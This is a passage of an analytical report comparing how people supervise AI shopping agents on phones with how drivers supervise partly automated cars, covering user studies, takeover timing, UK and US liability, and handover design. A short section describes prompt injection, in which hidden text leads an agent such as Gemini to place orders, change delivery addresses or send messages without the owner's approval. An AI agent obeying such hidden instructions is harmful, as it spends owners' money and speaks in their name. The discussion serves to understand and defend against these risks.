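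The researchers then asked 22 people to do half of the tasks themselves and to supervise an agent on the other half. The agent was OpenAI's Operator, which works in a web browser and had done best in the first part. Participants watched recordings of it, which they could pause or skip. These are some of the results:

| Design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
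| Extra item in the cart | 70% | 100% |
| Box ticked in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Tang and colleagues write that supervising helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in 10, no change in four and a decline in two. Each percentage comes from about a dozen people, so one or two could account for either decline. Overall, people supervising Operator still avoided more traps than people working alone.

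Participants didn't necessarily notice more manipulative designs when they supervised the agent. They reported seeing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. Many stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided a manipulative design they hadn't noticed. Stopping had no downside for them in the experiment, but at home the owner would then have to do the shopping by hand.

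Supervisors also tended to look only where the agent looked. One accepted a pack of bin bags that Operator had chosen, then revisited the site and decided the bags were too small. Another said the agent had clicked on a product before they had seen any others. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice.

Asking the user at the right moment did not always help. When Operator worked alone in the first part of the study, it stopped to ask for confirmation in five of the 16 tasks, including the three on which human supervisors later did worst. The study's method may partly explain this, because letting the recording play counted as approval. A real agent that waits for an answer would better protect a distracted user.

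The websites in this study were designed to fool people, and they fooled the agents too. An attacker can also target an agent directly through prompt injection, by hiding instructions for it in a web page, message or product description. Google warns that such instructions could lead Gemini to place an order without confirmation or change the delivery address. The text may be invisible to the owner, so even someone watching the live view might see nothing wrong until the agent acts on it.

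Participants in the study by Tang and colleagues were happy to let an agent fill in forms and search through settings, but wanted to choose products and approve spending themselves. One asked to see the agent's top three choices before it continued. With this approach, the grocery shopper would have to answer one more question, but would see some of the oat milks the agent would otherwise have rejected.

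## How phones and cars differ as things to supervise

A car is harder to supervise than a phone, largely because a driver rarely gets to choose when to check on it. A shopper who asks an agent on a phone for three kinds of oat milk can look at the results at any time. In a few other ways, the car is easier to supervise.

### Easy to use, hard to supervise

The usual definition of usability comes from the International Organization for Standardization's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018). It defines usability as the extent to which particular people can achieve particular goals in a particular setting with "effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction". People are effective if they reach the goal accurately and completely, and efficient if they use little time, effort, money or material to reach it. Satisfaction covers people's physical, mental and emotional responses.

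A Level 2 car can do well on all three and still be very hard to supervise. Suppose that 40 people each spend an hour on a motorway in a car that fails once in 10,000 minutes, the rate assumed earlier for the example about alarms. Nearly all of them arrive, with little effort, and say they enjoyed the trip. They have covered 2,400 minutes between them, so the probability that nobody met a failure is:

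0.9999²⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.79

The test would probably end with excellent marks for the car and no evidence about whether drivers can catch its mistakes.

ISO defines usability relative to a goal, which allows for a better test. If the goal is to notice that the car hasn't reacted to an obstacle, the test has to include an obstacle. Victor and colleagues included one on their test track, and 28% of the drivers hit it. ISO also lists avoiding harm as a separate outcome from usability, so a high usability score isn't meant to show that a system is safe.

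The effort of supervising is easy to underestimate. People who watched for hazards in Greenlee's simulator found it demanding and stressful, even though a driver whose hands and feet are idle appears to be doing no work. A phone agent saves a shopper taps, but the shopper would have learned from those taps that the large carton was out of stock. Someone who checks the cart properly has to find out afterwards some of what the taps would have shown.

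Measures that make drivers supervise well can also annoy them, though perhaps less than carmakers fear. In a 2022 IIHS survey of Level 2 car owners, a slim majority of the Tesla and GM owners whose system had locked them out for inattention found this irritating. But most respondents agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer once they knew the purpose, according to Fleet Management Weekly.

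### The phone and the car compared

The table compares an agent filling a shopping cart with a car steering itself on a motorway.

| | Phone agent | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Minutes or hours | Perhaps a second or two at Level 2, about ten seconds at Level 3 |
| Is pausing safe? | Yes | Only if the car can stop somewhere safe |
| Can the user undo an error? | Usually, until payment | A drift within the lane, yes; a collision, no |
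| Who suffers from an error? | Mostly the owner, who loses money or time | People in the car and strangers outside it |
| How often does the user practise? | At every order | Ordinary driving often, emergencies almost never |
| How visible is the system's state? | The cart is easy to read, but the choices behind it are hidden | The road is in view, but what the car has failed to detect is not |
| Who knows the goal? | The owner | Almost any competent driver |

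Suppose someone needs five seconds to finish reading a message. In a car at 130 km/h, they travel 181 metres in that time. If they are buying groceries on a phone, the order stays at the payment page for five seconds longer and the price doesn't change. The driver can't pause the car to gain time, because stopping takes another 163 metres even with fairly hard braking.

A driver who is watching the road can see a stationary lorry whether or not the car has detected it, and so can check the system independently. A phone owner who reads only the agent's summary of its shopping can't do this, and has to open the cart to check what is in it.

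The difference in the last row of the table matters for how long each supervising job will last. People mostly agree on what good driving is, so a remote assistant can help a car without knowing its passengers, and engineers can write software that needs less and less help. But a remote assistant looking at a shopping cart on someone's phone can't tell that the shopper's mother no longer likes oat milk. The phone may therefore keep its supervisor longer than the car does, even though the phone is easier to supervise.

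### Where the comparison fails

A phone agent can also do things that nobody can undo. If it sends "running late, start without me" to the owner's boss instead of a friend, the owner may be able to delete the message, but the boss may already have read it. Google warns that instructions hidden in an app could trick Gemini into sending messages through the app's chat function, and the recipient can't tell that the owner didn't write them. Crash detection is another exception, because it gives the user a deadline and a false alarm takes up dispatchers' time.

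Some driving leaves more room for error than the table indicates. A car parking itself at 5 km/h moves 1.4 metres in a second. If the driver takes one second to press the brake, the car stops within about 1.6 metres, and it then blocks nobody except perhaps another driver. Someone still has to watch, because the car would travel seven metres during five seconds of inattention, far enough to hit a child. But stopping is a safe response to almost any doubt while parking, unlike in the fast lane of a motorway.

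Comparing actions is therefore more useful than comparing devices. The most important differences are whether the system can wait without causing harm and whether someone can reverse the result. A phone can safely leave a shopping cart half-filled, and the user can empty it later. A message can wait as a draft but is hard to withdraw once sent. A parking car can stop at any point, while a car at motorway speed cannot safely wait, and nobody can undo an injury caused by either.

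### What drivers think the car is doing

Mode confusion is older than automated driving. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (2025) cites research from the 1980s on designing text editors so that people don't mistake which mode is active. Typing with Caps Lock on by accident is this kind of error, and the capital letters soon reveal it. A driver who wrongly believes that the car is steering may not find out until the next bend.

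Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, studied what owners of Level 2 cars expect the system to do when they steer a little themselves, for example to give a lorry more room. At the time of the study, Ford and Nissan systems kept helping to steer while the driver adjusted position in the lane, but Tesla and GM systems stopped. Tesla drivers then had to switch the system back on. GM systems could resume by themselves, sometimes after a delay, but only once the driver had returned to the middle of the lane and stopped steering. Owners who watched a video of such an adjustment tended to think their own system would stay on, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*.

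A Tesla or GM owner who makes this mistake has very little time to correct it. If a car at 110 km/h points one degree away from the direction of its lane, it moves sideways at about half a metre per second. With 0.9 metres to spare on each side, it crosses the line in less than two seconds. The survey asked about a video, though, and in a real car a chime or dashboard light might alert some drivers to the mistake in time.

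Phone owners can make the same mistake, with less serious consequences. While an agent is ordering groceries, the owner might take control to type a password, then put the phone down and assume that the agent has resumed. If it hasn't, the groceries won't arrive.

### How owners learn what the system can't do

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) surveyed 3,466 people and compared those who had bought their cars new with those who had bought them used. It asked about adaptive cruise control and lane centring, the two functions that make up a typical Level 2 system. Buyers of new cars rated their own understanding of both functions more highly, but tests found no difference between the groups. Both had a "moderate but incomplete" grasp of the systems. Anything new buyers had gained from the showroom or the manual seems to have improved their confidence more than their knowledge.

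People learn from experience mostly about the limits they run into. Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems tested this in *The Evolution of Mental Model, Trust and Acceptance of Adaptive Cruise Control in Relation to Initial Information* (2013). They gave 51 people a correct, incomplete or incorrect description of a cruise control system and had them drive with it three times in a simulator over six weeks. People's ideas of the system became more accurate as they used it, but they tended to forget problems that were in the description and never occurred on the drives.

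This makes trial and error a poor way to learn about rare failures. A driver will discover within days that the cruise control leaves too large a gap in heavy traffic. But they may never learn from ordinary trips that it fails to respond to stationary cars at high speed, as Ford's did, and their first encounter with that failure could be fatal. Reading the manual once wouldn't be enough either if people forget warnings that their experience never confirms.

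A software update can also make what a driver has correctly learned about a car out of date. In 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because its Full Self-Driving software let them roll through some junctions at up to 5.6 mph when they should have stopped. Tesla removed the function with an over-the-air update, so owners who had learned to expect a slow roll now had a car that stopped. That change made the car safer, but an update that improves lane-keeping on most bends could make it less safe for a while if drivers relax before they learn which bends it still fails on. It is hard to say how often this happens, because a driver who crashes after an update might have crashed without it.

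### What the name suggests

People who never open the manual still see a product's name. In the 2022 IIHS survey of 600 regular users, 53% of owners of cars with GM's Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, according to Claims Journal's *Many US Drivers Treat Partially Automated Cars as Self-Driving* (2022).

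The word "Assist" may partly explain the low figure, but IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* notes that the owners also differed. Most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men, while Nissan's were evenly split between men and women, and their ages differed too. Super Cruise also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which would make the car seem more capable to anyone.

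IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* describes an earlier survey that better separates the effect of a system's name from that of the car, because it gave people the names of five Level 2 systems without saying who made them. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. People may have recognised Autopilot from the news, so even this result probably reflects Tesla's publicity as well as the word.

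*Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that carmakers have a strong incentive to blur the difference between a Level 2 car and a driverless one, and that drivers who overrate the car then pay less attention. Tesla is fighting a class action by buyers who say it made false promises about "self-driving" cars. The company argues that nothing proves every buyer saw the statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. to Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

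From 7 January 2027, Britain will restrict the use of eight terms, including "self-driving", "driverless" and "drive itself". Companies may use them only for vehicles that the government has authorised or listed as able to drive themselves, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). "Autonomous emergency braking" remains legal because it describes one feature. "Autopilot" is not among the eight, but a separate offence covers any marketing likely to convince people that an unauthorised car can drive itself. A conviction can bring up to two years in prison, according to the Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026). "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" contains a protected term, so Tesla would presumably need another name for it in Britain.

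### Who is responsible for a mistake

Google tells owners that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including "mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". Google admits that the agent could complete a purchase without asking, and the owner seems to be responsible for that too, though a court or card company might decide otherwise. The rule is harsh on an owner who had no chance to approve the purchase, but the sums are usually small and the person who pays is the one who chose to use the agent.

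A Level 2 driver is in a similar legal position, but with far more at stake. They are still the driver, so traffic law applies as if they were steering.

At Level 3 this becomes harder to defend, because the car invites the driver to look away. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) deals with the problem by creating a new legal role, the user-in-charge. This is a person who sits where they could control an authorised car while its automated feature is doing the driving. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* compares the arrangement to Level 3. The Act calls a takeover request a "transition demand", and the time budget is the "transition period". The user's protection from prosecution for the way the car drives depends on when the offence happens:

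| When the offence happens | Position of the user-in-charge |
|---|---|
| Before any takeover request | Protected |
| During the transition period, before taking control | Protected |
| After taking control, because of something the car did earlier | Protected, unless their own driving falls below that of a careful and competent driver |
| After the period ends without a takeover | Liable, unless the car broke the rules on dealing safely with an unresponsive user |

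The third row is favourable to someone who takes control two seconds before a crash that the car has already made unavoidable. It is less clear how it would apply to a driver who hits a barrier half a minute after taking control, while still readjusting to steering. Under the Act, a court would judge that driver by what one could expect "in the circumstances", and would have to decide whether those circumstances include having just looked up from a film.

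The Act requires the government to make the transition period long enough for the user to prepare and take control, but it does not set a number of seconds. The government must also ensure that the car drives safely until the user takes control. Users with disabilities must be able to perceive the request.

The protection covers only the way the car drives, so it wouldn't help a user who is drunk. A user who walks away from a badly parked car can still get a parking fine. A user who tampers with the car so that the feature works outside its authorised area loses the protection. If the government withdraws a car's authorisation, a user who couldn't reasonably have known about it stays protected.

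Anyone who claims the protection in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the transition period hadn't ended. The evidence will usually be in the car's data, which the user may not control. Insurers also worry about access to this data, which Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists among the main issues still to settle.

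British drivers can't rely on any of this yet. On 12 June 2026, the official text still listed the user-in-charge sections as not in force. A permit scheme for automated taxis and buses began in May 2026, but in late July Simmons & Simmons wrote that much of the wider framework depended on further legislation. By late September, the government was preparing another consultation, and the industry expected wider use of approved cars from 2027.

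### Benavides v. Tesla

American courts have begun to divide responsibility for crashes between driver and manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

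In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla therefore owes $243 million, which is more than the full compensation, even though the jury considered the crash mostly someone else's fault.

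Tesla blames McGee and has argued that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. The plaintiffs say the name "Autopilot" misled him and defects in the car contributed to the crash, as Curley (2026) reported in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*. Both accounts could be largely true. McGee should have been looking at the road, and a company that sells a system for people to supervise can expect some of them to be distracted by something like a dropped phone.

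Tesla asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict, partly because the jury had heard about Elon Musk's statements on Autopilot. She refused in February 2026, finding that Tesla had raised no new argument to justify it (Electrek, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla that July. The appeal was still open on 9 November, when Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that Tesla was again asking the court to throw out the verdict. The case shows that a jury may hold a carmaker partly responsible for an inattentive Level 2 driver, but other courts can't treat the result as settled until the appeal is decided.

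### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

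The Tempe crash fits her argument well. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, although it had delayed the car's emergency braking. The operator was at fault for watching television at work, but she was also the only one convicted. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The reply to Elish is that some identifiable person has to be accountable. If drivers could always blame the software and companies could always blame the driver, victims would have nobody to claim against and drivers would have less reason to watch. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven make a version of this case in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They want what a system does to be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities and knows that others may fairly hold them responsible.

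A Level 2 driver meets this condition only in part. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) recreated the driver's position in a simulator. The researchers told participants that the system might make mistakes and that they would need to intervene, then had the car steer towards a motorcycle without any alert. The participants knew they were responsible, but a briefing like this probably doesn't also give people a working knowledge of the system, given how incomplete owners' understanding was in the AAA Foundation's survey.

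Someone other than the nearest person can be accountable for what an automated system does. Under the UK Act, every authorised car must have a company or other body with general responsibility for keeping it safe and legal when it drives itself. A public register must name that body, so someone hit by the car would know whom to ask. Gemini's users have no comparable arrangement. When they approve a cart, they also accept responsibility for products the agent rejected without showing them.

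## How to design a handover

A company that relies on a person to correct its system also leaves that person with part of the blame, so it should give them a fair chance to succeed. This takes nine design decisions, and their order matters because the earlier ones limit the later ones. A designer who begins with the sound of the alarm may later find that no driver could respond to it in time.

### Whether to involve a person

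A person is useful if they correct more errors than they cause. Say a system gets a decision wrong with probability *p*. The person corrects a share *q* of the wrong decisions but spoils a share *f* of the right ones. If every error costs *L* and the person's time costs *c*, involving them is worthwhile when:

(*p* × *q* − (1 − *p*) × *f*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose an agent gets 2% of grocery orders wrong and each error costs $10. If the owner reviews every order, catches half of the errors and never spoils a correct order, approval saves ten cents per order on average. That is worth 30 seconds of checking to an owner who values their time at $12 an hour. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.2%, approval is worth only three seconds per order, and a spending limit set in advance would make more sense.

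The same rule is much harder for drivers to meet in an emergency. If automatic steering responds correctly in 99% of emergencies, even a driver who corrected every failure could spoil no more than about 1% of the correct responses without causing more failures than they prevented. Hardly anyone could do this with only a second to think. Emergencies are therefore best left to the machine, as Bainbridge advised, although nobody will then correct its failures.

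### What happens if nobody answers

Someone will eventually miss an alert, so before designing one, the designer should decide what the system will do if no one responds. If waiting does no harm, the system should wait, as it can with an online shopping cart. A moving car can't simply wait, so it usually stops in a safe place. This requires backup brakes, steering and sensors, which are expensive.

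Giving up a small part of the task is sometimes a better default than stopping. If the driver doesn't respond before an exit, the car could stay on the motorway and leave at the next one. The trip takes longer, but the car doesn't have to stop beside fast traffic. Acting without an answer makes sense mainly when silence is a sign of trouble, as it is after a crash.

The default also has to work when thousands of systems need help at once, as Waymo's did not in the San Francisco power cut.

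### Traded or shared control

In traded control, either the driver or the system steers. In shared control, both do, and the steering wheel is how they communicate. A motor applies a torque to the wheel, which the driver feels and can follow or resist. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), which describes a system for teaching racing skills, adds the two torques together:

τ(wheel) = τ(driver) + τ(system)

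The system's torque depends on how far the wheel is from the angle that the software wants. In the simplest version:

τ(system) = *k* × (target angle − actual angle)

Suppose *k* is 0.3 newton metres per degree, an invented value. If the software's target angle is four degrees further left, the motor pushes the wheel left with 1.2 newton metres. A driver who agrees lets the wheel turn. A driver who has seen a cyclist on the left holds the wheel still by pushing right with equal force, and feels the motor pushing back. A larger *k* makes the system steer more accurately when its target is correct, but also makes its mistakes harder to overrule.

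Traded control instead needs a threshold at which the system hands over to the driver. In the simulator study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, the system stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, about as much as a small apple hanging from the rim of the wheel would apply.

de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, wrote up a debate that they had staged for students over ten years. Abbink argues for shared control in any car whose driver is still responsible for its mistakes. Drivers who keep their hands on the wheel can feel where the system struggles and correct it without switching it off, and they also keep practising. He cites a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues in which the automation failed silently just before a bend. Drivers who were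 sharing control stayed in their lane, while all of those who had left the steering to the car went off the road.

De Winter replies that a complete failure just before a bend is very rare, and that the everyday benefits of shared control are small. On a narrow simulated road, shared control reduced drivers' average distance from the centre of the lane from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. They also drove faster, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which could cancel the benefit. The driver and the system may also push against each other, for example when only one of them starts to overtake.

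De Winter's strongest evidence comes from a simulator study of emergency steering by Bhardwaj and colleagues. He uses it to estimate what would happen in 1,000 emergencies if the system steered correctly in 99% of them and into danger in the rest. The system alone would crash 10 times. With shared control, there would be 55 crashes if the system pushed hard on the wheel and 228 if it pushed gently. This is a good argument for automatic emergency manoeuvres, but it is less relevant to an hour of ordinary lane-keeping, where the danger is that the system doesn't recognise an emergency at all.

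Petermeijer accuses both of choosing convenient results. He points out that there is little evidence that holding the wheel keeps a driver's mind on the road, and that corrections can be annoying under either arrangement. In a test-track study he worked on, the car steered too close to a parked vehicle. Drivers preferred shared control, even though it resisted them when they intervened, whereas traded control switched off. He concludes that traded control suits simple surroundings, where the system can give plenty of notice, and shared control suits moderately complex ones, where the system's limits are hard to predict. The curves he draws to illustrate this are hypothetical.

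Abbink accepts traded control once carmakers take responsibility for what the system does, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. This suggests using shared control for Level 2, traded control for Level 3 and automatic braking in both. Drivers can't read a book under shared control, but they shouldn't be reading one at Level 2 anyway.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 tried both arrangements. The more the driver and the system pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Drivers liked gentle guidance that matched what they were already trying to do.

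### How much time to allow

The time budget should cover the takeover time of the slowest drivers the design is meant to serve, plus the time they need to act once they have control. Drivers holding a phone took 4 seconds on average to take over, and under the skewed distribution assumed earlier, one in 1,000 would need more than about 15 seconds. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, drivers needed at least 4 seconds after taking control to keep collisions below the researchers' limit. Adding the two gives a budget of about 19 seconds.

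Starting from the average takeover time gives a very different budget. Liang and colleagues subtracted typical takeover times from the budgets that various studies had recommended and found an average buffer of 6 seconds. Adding this to an average takeover time of 4 seconds gives a budget of 10 seconds, which is 5 seconds too short for the slowest driver in 1,000.

Recommended handover times range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers tested different speeds and had different aims. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. In another, researchers recommended 10 seconds because they also wanted takeovers to be efficient.

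Longer budgets slow drivers down, but the effect seems to level off. In a 2024 experiment that Liang and colleagues list, drivers took 2.1 seconds on average with a 3-second budget, 3.5 seconds with 11 and 3.1 seconds with 15. Extending the warning from 3 to 15 seconds therefore added about one second of delay.

The bigger problem is detecting events far enough ahead. A car at 130 km/h covers 722 metres in 20 seconds, so 20 seconds' warning is realistic mainly for events on a map, such as exits and known roadworks. For anything sudden, the car has to slow down or stop without waiting for the driver.

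Some researchers want the car to predict each driver's takeover time and adjust the time budget accordingly. If a camera detects a phone in the driver's hand, the car could reasonably request a takeover earlier. Shortening the budget for drivers who look alert is riskier, because drivers whom the software mistakes for alert would also get less time.

### What the alert says, and through which senses

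Combining two senses works slightly better than using one. Liang and colleagues include these average takeover times from a 2019 experiment by Yoon, Kim and Ji:

| Signal | Driver talking on the phone | Driver watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 seconds | 2.42 seconds |
| Vibration | 2.49 seconds | 2.18 seconds |
| Sound | 2.32 seconds | 2.23 seconds |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 seconds | 1.97 seconds |
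| Visual and vibration | 2.15 seconds | 1.88 seconds |
| Vibration and sound | 2.18 seconds | 2.05 seconds |
| All three | 2.22 seconds | 1.95 seconds |

Adding a second signal saves 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, and adding a third saves no more time. These averages understate the value of the second signal, which is mainly meant to reach drivers who would otherwise notice nothing, such as those wearing headphones. However, people find combined alerts more annoying as well as more urgent.

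An early warning gives the driver time to finish a sentence before a takeover request arrives. In *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA* (Pakdamanian, Kraus and colleagues, 2022), 20 young drivers in a simulator received a gentle warning about 40 seconds before each request. In one session, the warning matched what the driver was doing. Drivers playing a phone game received a text message, those watching a film felt the seat vibrate, those reading heard a voice, and those talking saw a message on the windscreen. In the other session, every warning was a sound. Drivers were more aware of the situation and took over more safely with the matched warnings.

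Both sessions included early warnings, so the experiment supports matching the warnings to the driver's activity but doesn't show that early warnings are better than none. Pakdamanian and colleagues cite a study by van der Heiden and colleagues in which drivers who heard a warning 20 seconds before the request to take over put their task aside sooner and looked at the road more.

The simulated hazards included fallen trees and broken-down cars. At 80 km/h, the speed implied by the experiment's distances, a real car would have to detect a fallen tree from about a kilometre away to warn the driver as early. Early warnings are therefore practical mostly for the same events that allow long time budgets. Drivers will also get used to ignoring early warnings if many of them turn out to be unnecessary.

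The message should name the event and then the action, as in "Exit in two kilometres. Please take the wheel." *Driver Assistant* (2025) compares a language model with a conventional system that speaks short messages such as "Construction zone approaching". Short messages leave the driver more time to respond, because a 12-word sentence takes about four seconds to say, more than half of a seven-second lead time. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) sensibly combines lead times of 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds with eight alert formats, which range from a plain sound to an urgent message about the risk.

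### How the driver catches up with the traffic

Clark (2020), in *Designing Interactions in Automated Vehicles*, reviewed how nurses, air traffic controllers and power plant operators hand over work to colleagues. An incoming air traffic controller plugs in a headset and watches the radar before taking over, and the outgoing controller stays for a while afterwards to watch. Energy companies allow more handover time for staff who have been away longer. A car can likewise give the driver more notice after a long period of automation, and keep emergency braking on after the driver takes control.

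Clark then tested four kinds of spoken handover on 40 people, who worked in pairs in a simulator with two steering wheels. One person played the automated system and handed over to the other before a motorway exit. The checklist covered hazards, lane, fuel, speed, exit and the action to take.

| Handover | What the incoming driver did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist with read-back | Repeated each item aloud | Nine comments called it frustrating |
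| Checklist as questions | Answered questions such as what was in the left lane | More sideways movement after takeover than with read-back or open questions |
| Open questions | Asked whatever they wanted to know | Ten comments praised getting the information they wanted |
| Countdown | Waited up to 60 seconds with no information | Eight comments called it unsafe |

Drivers found open questions and the countdown less demanding than either checklist. The result for the checklist with questions is surprising, because answering the questions made drivers look around, which should help. Perhaps they were still thinking about their answers when they began to steer.

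With open questions, a driver can't ask about a motorcycle they don't know is there, so the system should mention any immediate hazard unprompted and let the driver ask about the rest.

In a later experiment, Clark tested a voice assistant called Steeri on 46 people. A researcher secretly chose its answers from another room. The basic version of the car had only lights, beeps and very short spoken prompts. A second version added Steeri's fuller spoken guidance and a windscreen display, and a third also let drivers ask questions before routine handovers. Thirty-eight people ranked the basic version last, and 29 ranked the third version first. Drivers made slightly larger steering movements after taking over from the basic version.

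Being able to ask questions made no measurable difference to how people drove, so the evidence that it improves safety is weak. The simulated road had few bends, and a researcher in the next room answered the questions. A real assistant would be much more likely to misunderstand them.

### Proof that control has passed

To avoid confusion about who is flying, one pilot says "you have control" and the other immediately replies "I have control". Cars need an equivalent because a driver can have a hand on the wheel without having accepted control.

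For a planned handover, the car can require the driver to hold the wheel, watch the road, glance at the relevant mirror and take a deliberate action such as pressing a button. It should then announce that the driver has control. These actions don't prove that the driver understands the traffic, but doing all of them by reflex is harder than doing just one.

Stricter checks that the driver is attentive take longer, and a camera may fail to recognise an attentive driver in sunglasses. A driver who sees a danger must also be able to override the system at once by steering or braking firmly, without having to pass a check first.

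On a phone, a fingerprint proves who approved a payment. It doesn't prove that they read the order.

### Handing control back

Drivers should return control to the car by a deliberate act. In the traded-control condition of *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, the system began to resume steering once the driver's torque had stayed below a threshold for a second. This is convenient, but a driver who relaxes their grip could hand back control without meaning to. The researchers chose a simple version of traded control for comparison and don't present it as the best one.

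Clark's handback had more steps. A pulsing blue light showed that automation was available. The driver pressed a button, then kept hold of the controls until a message and a green light confirmed that the system was driving. The wait is the important step because it prevents the driver from letting go before the system has taken over. If only a Level 2 feature is available, the message has to tell the driver to keep watching the road.

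Drivers would soon tire of pressing a button after every small correction, as Tesla owners probably do when they have to switch the system back on after moving over for a lorry. Shared control avoids this because the system never stops steering. A sensible design would let the driver nudge the car within the lane and require a formal handback only after a full takeover.

A phone agent should read the screen again when the owner hands a task back, because an owner who took over to type a password may also have emptied the cart or switched to another account.

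### Practice and training

Drivers respond faster after a few takeovers, but the benefit may not last until the next real one. de Winter and colleagues reproduce results from a 1958 experiment in which people learned to keep a model plane level. When they returned one or two years later, they performed worse at first but recovered in about 15 minutes. That is soon enough for a pilot in a simulator, but a driver at 130 km/h would travel more than 30 kilometres in that time.

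Evidence that automation erodes real skills is limited. De Winter and colleagues cite a study in which short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings. But the two groups flew different aircraft, so lack of practice may not explain the whole difference.

Training can also change how people communicate. Before Clark's volunteers tried the four kinds of handover, 85% of their unscripted handovers consisted only of an announcement and a reply. Afterwards, the share fell to 30%. The volunteers had just rehearsed the alternatives, so it is hard to say how long the change would last.

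It is less clear whether a steering wheel that pushes back can teach people to drive. *Cyber Racing Coach* uses one for this, and can reduce the help until the driver steers alone. De Winter cites motor-learning research that found physically guiding someone's movements doesn't help them learn and may hinder it. Reducing the help is probably the right precaution, because the learner must eventually drive without it.

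A practical scheme would first have the owner rehearse a takeover on a quiet road before the car allows them to use Level 3. *Dynamics of Affective States During Takeover Requests in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a study of older drivers, included a practice takeover in a ten-minute introductory drive. The car could later offer a practice request to anyone who hadn't had a real one for a month. The driver would lose a few minutes of reading, and should be able to postpone the practice in heavy traffic.

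### Specification for a planned motorway exit

A Level 3 car is travelling at 130 km/h while its driver reads on a phone. The route leaves the motorway at an exit that the system can't handle.

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The exit is 100 seconds (3.6 km) ahead, and the car is already in the lane nearest to it |
| Early notice | A spoken message and a banner on the phone: "Your exit is in three and a half kilometres. Ready to drive?" |
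| Takeover request | If the driver answers yes, a sound, seat vibration and dashboard message 60 seconds (2.2 km) before the exit: "Please take the wheel", plus any immediate hazard |
| Time allowed | 20 seconds, which leaves 40 seconds (1.4 km) of manual driving before the exit |
| Proof of control | Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road, a mirror glance and a button press; the car replies "You have control" |
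| Default | No answer to the notice: continue to the next exit. No takeover after the request: hazard lights, then a stop on the hard shoulder |
| Test measures | Late takeovers, sharp steering or braking, mirror checks, missed exits and unnecessary stops |

The 20 seconds allow for the slowest driver in 1,000. The 40 seconds come from the simulator study by Merat and colleagues, in which drivers needed about that long to steady their steering. Regulation No. 157 requires only that the car can stop before the exit, so a request 524 metres away is enough. A driver who took control nine seconds after that request would reach the exit 5.5 seconds later, which is legal but leaves too little time to get used to the steering.

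Continuing to the next exit is a minor inconvenience by comparison. If exits are ten kilometres apart, a driver who misses one travels up to 20 extra kilometres, which takes about nine minutes at 130 km/h. The car has to change its route before it issues a takeover request, because the regulation's stopping sequence applies once the request is issued. Approval authorities would also have to accept this approach.

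Some drivers may not answer the notice because they are asleep or ill. The car's usual checks should detect many of them, and a second unanswered notice should lead to a full takeover request. The car can't postpone the handover forever, so it must also issue a full takeover request before the last exit it can use as an alternative.

### Specification for a phone purchase

An agent has filled a grocery cart and reached the payment page. The owner is cooking.

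| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The payment page; earlier if an item is unavailable and the owner's instructions don't cover a replacement |
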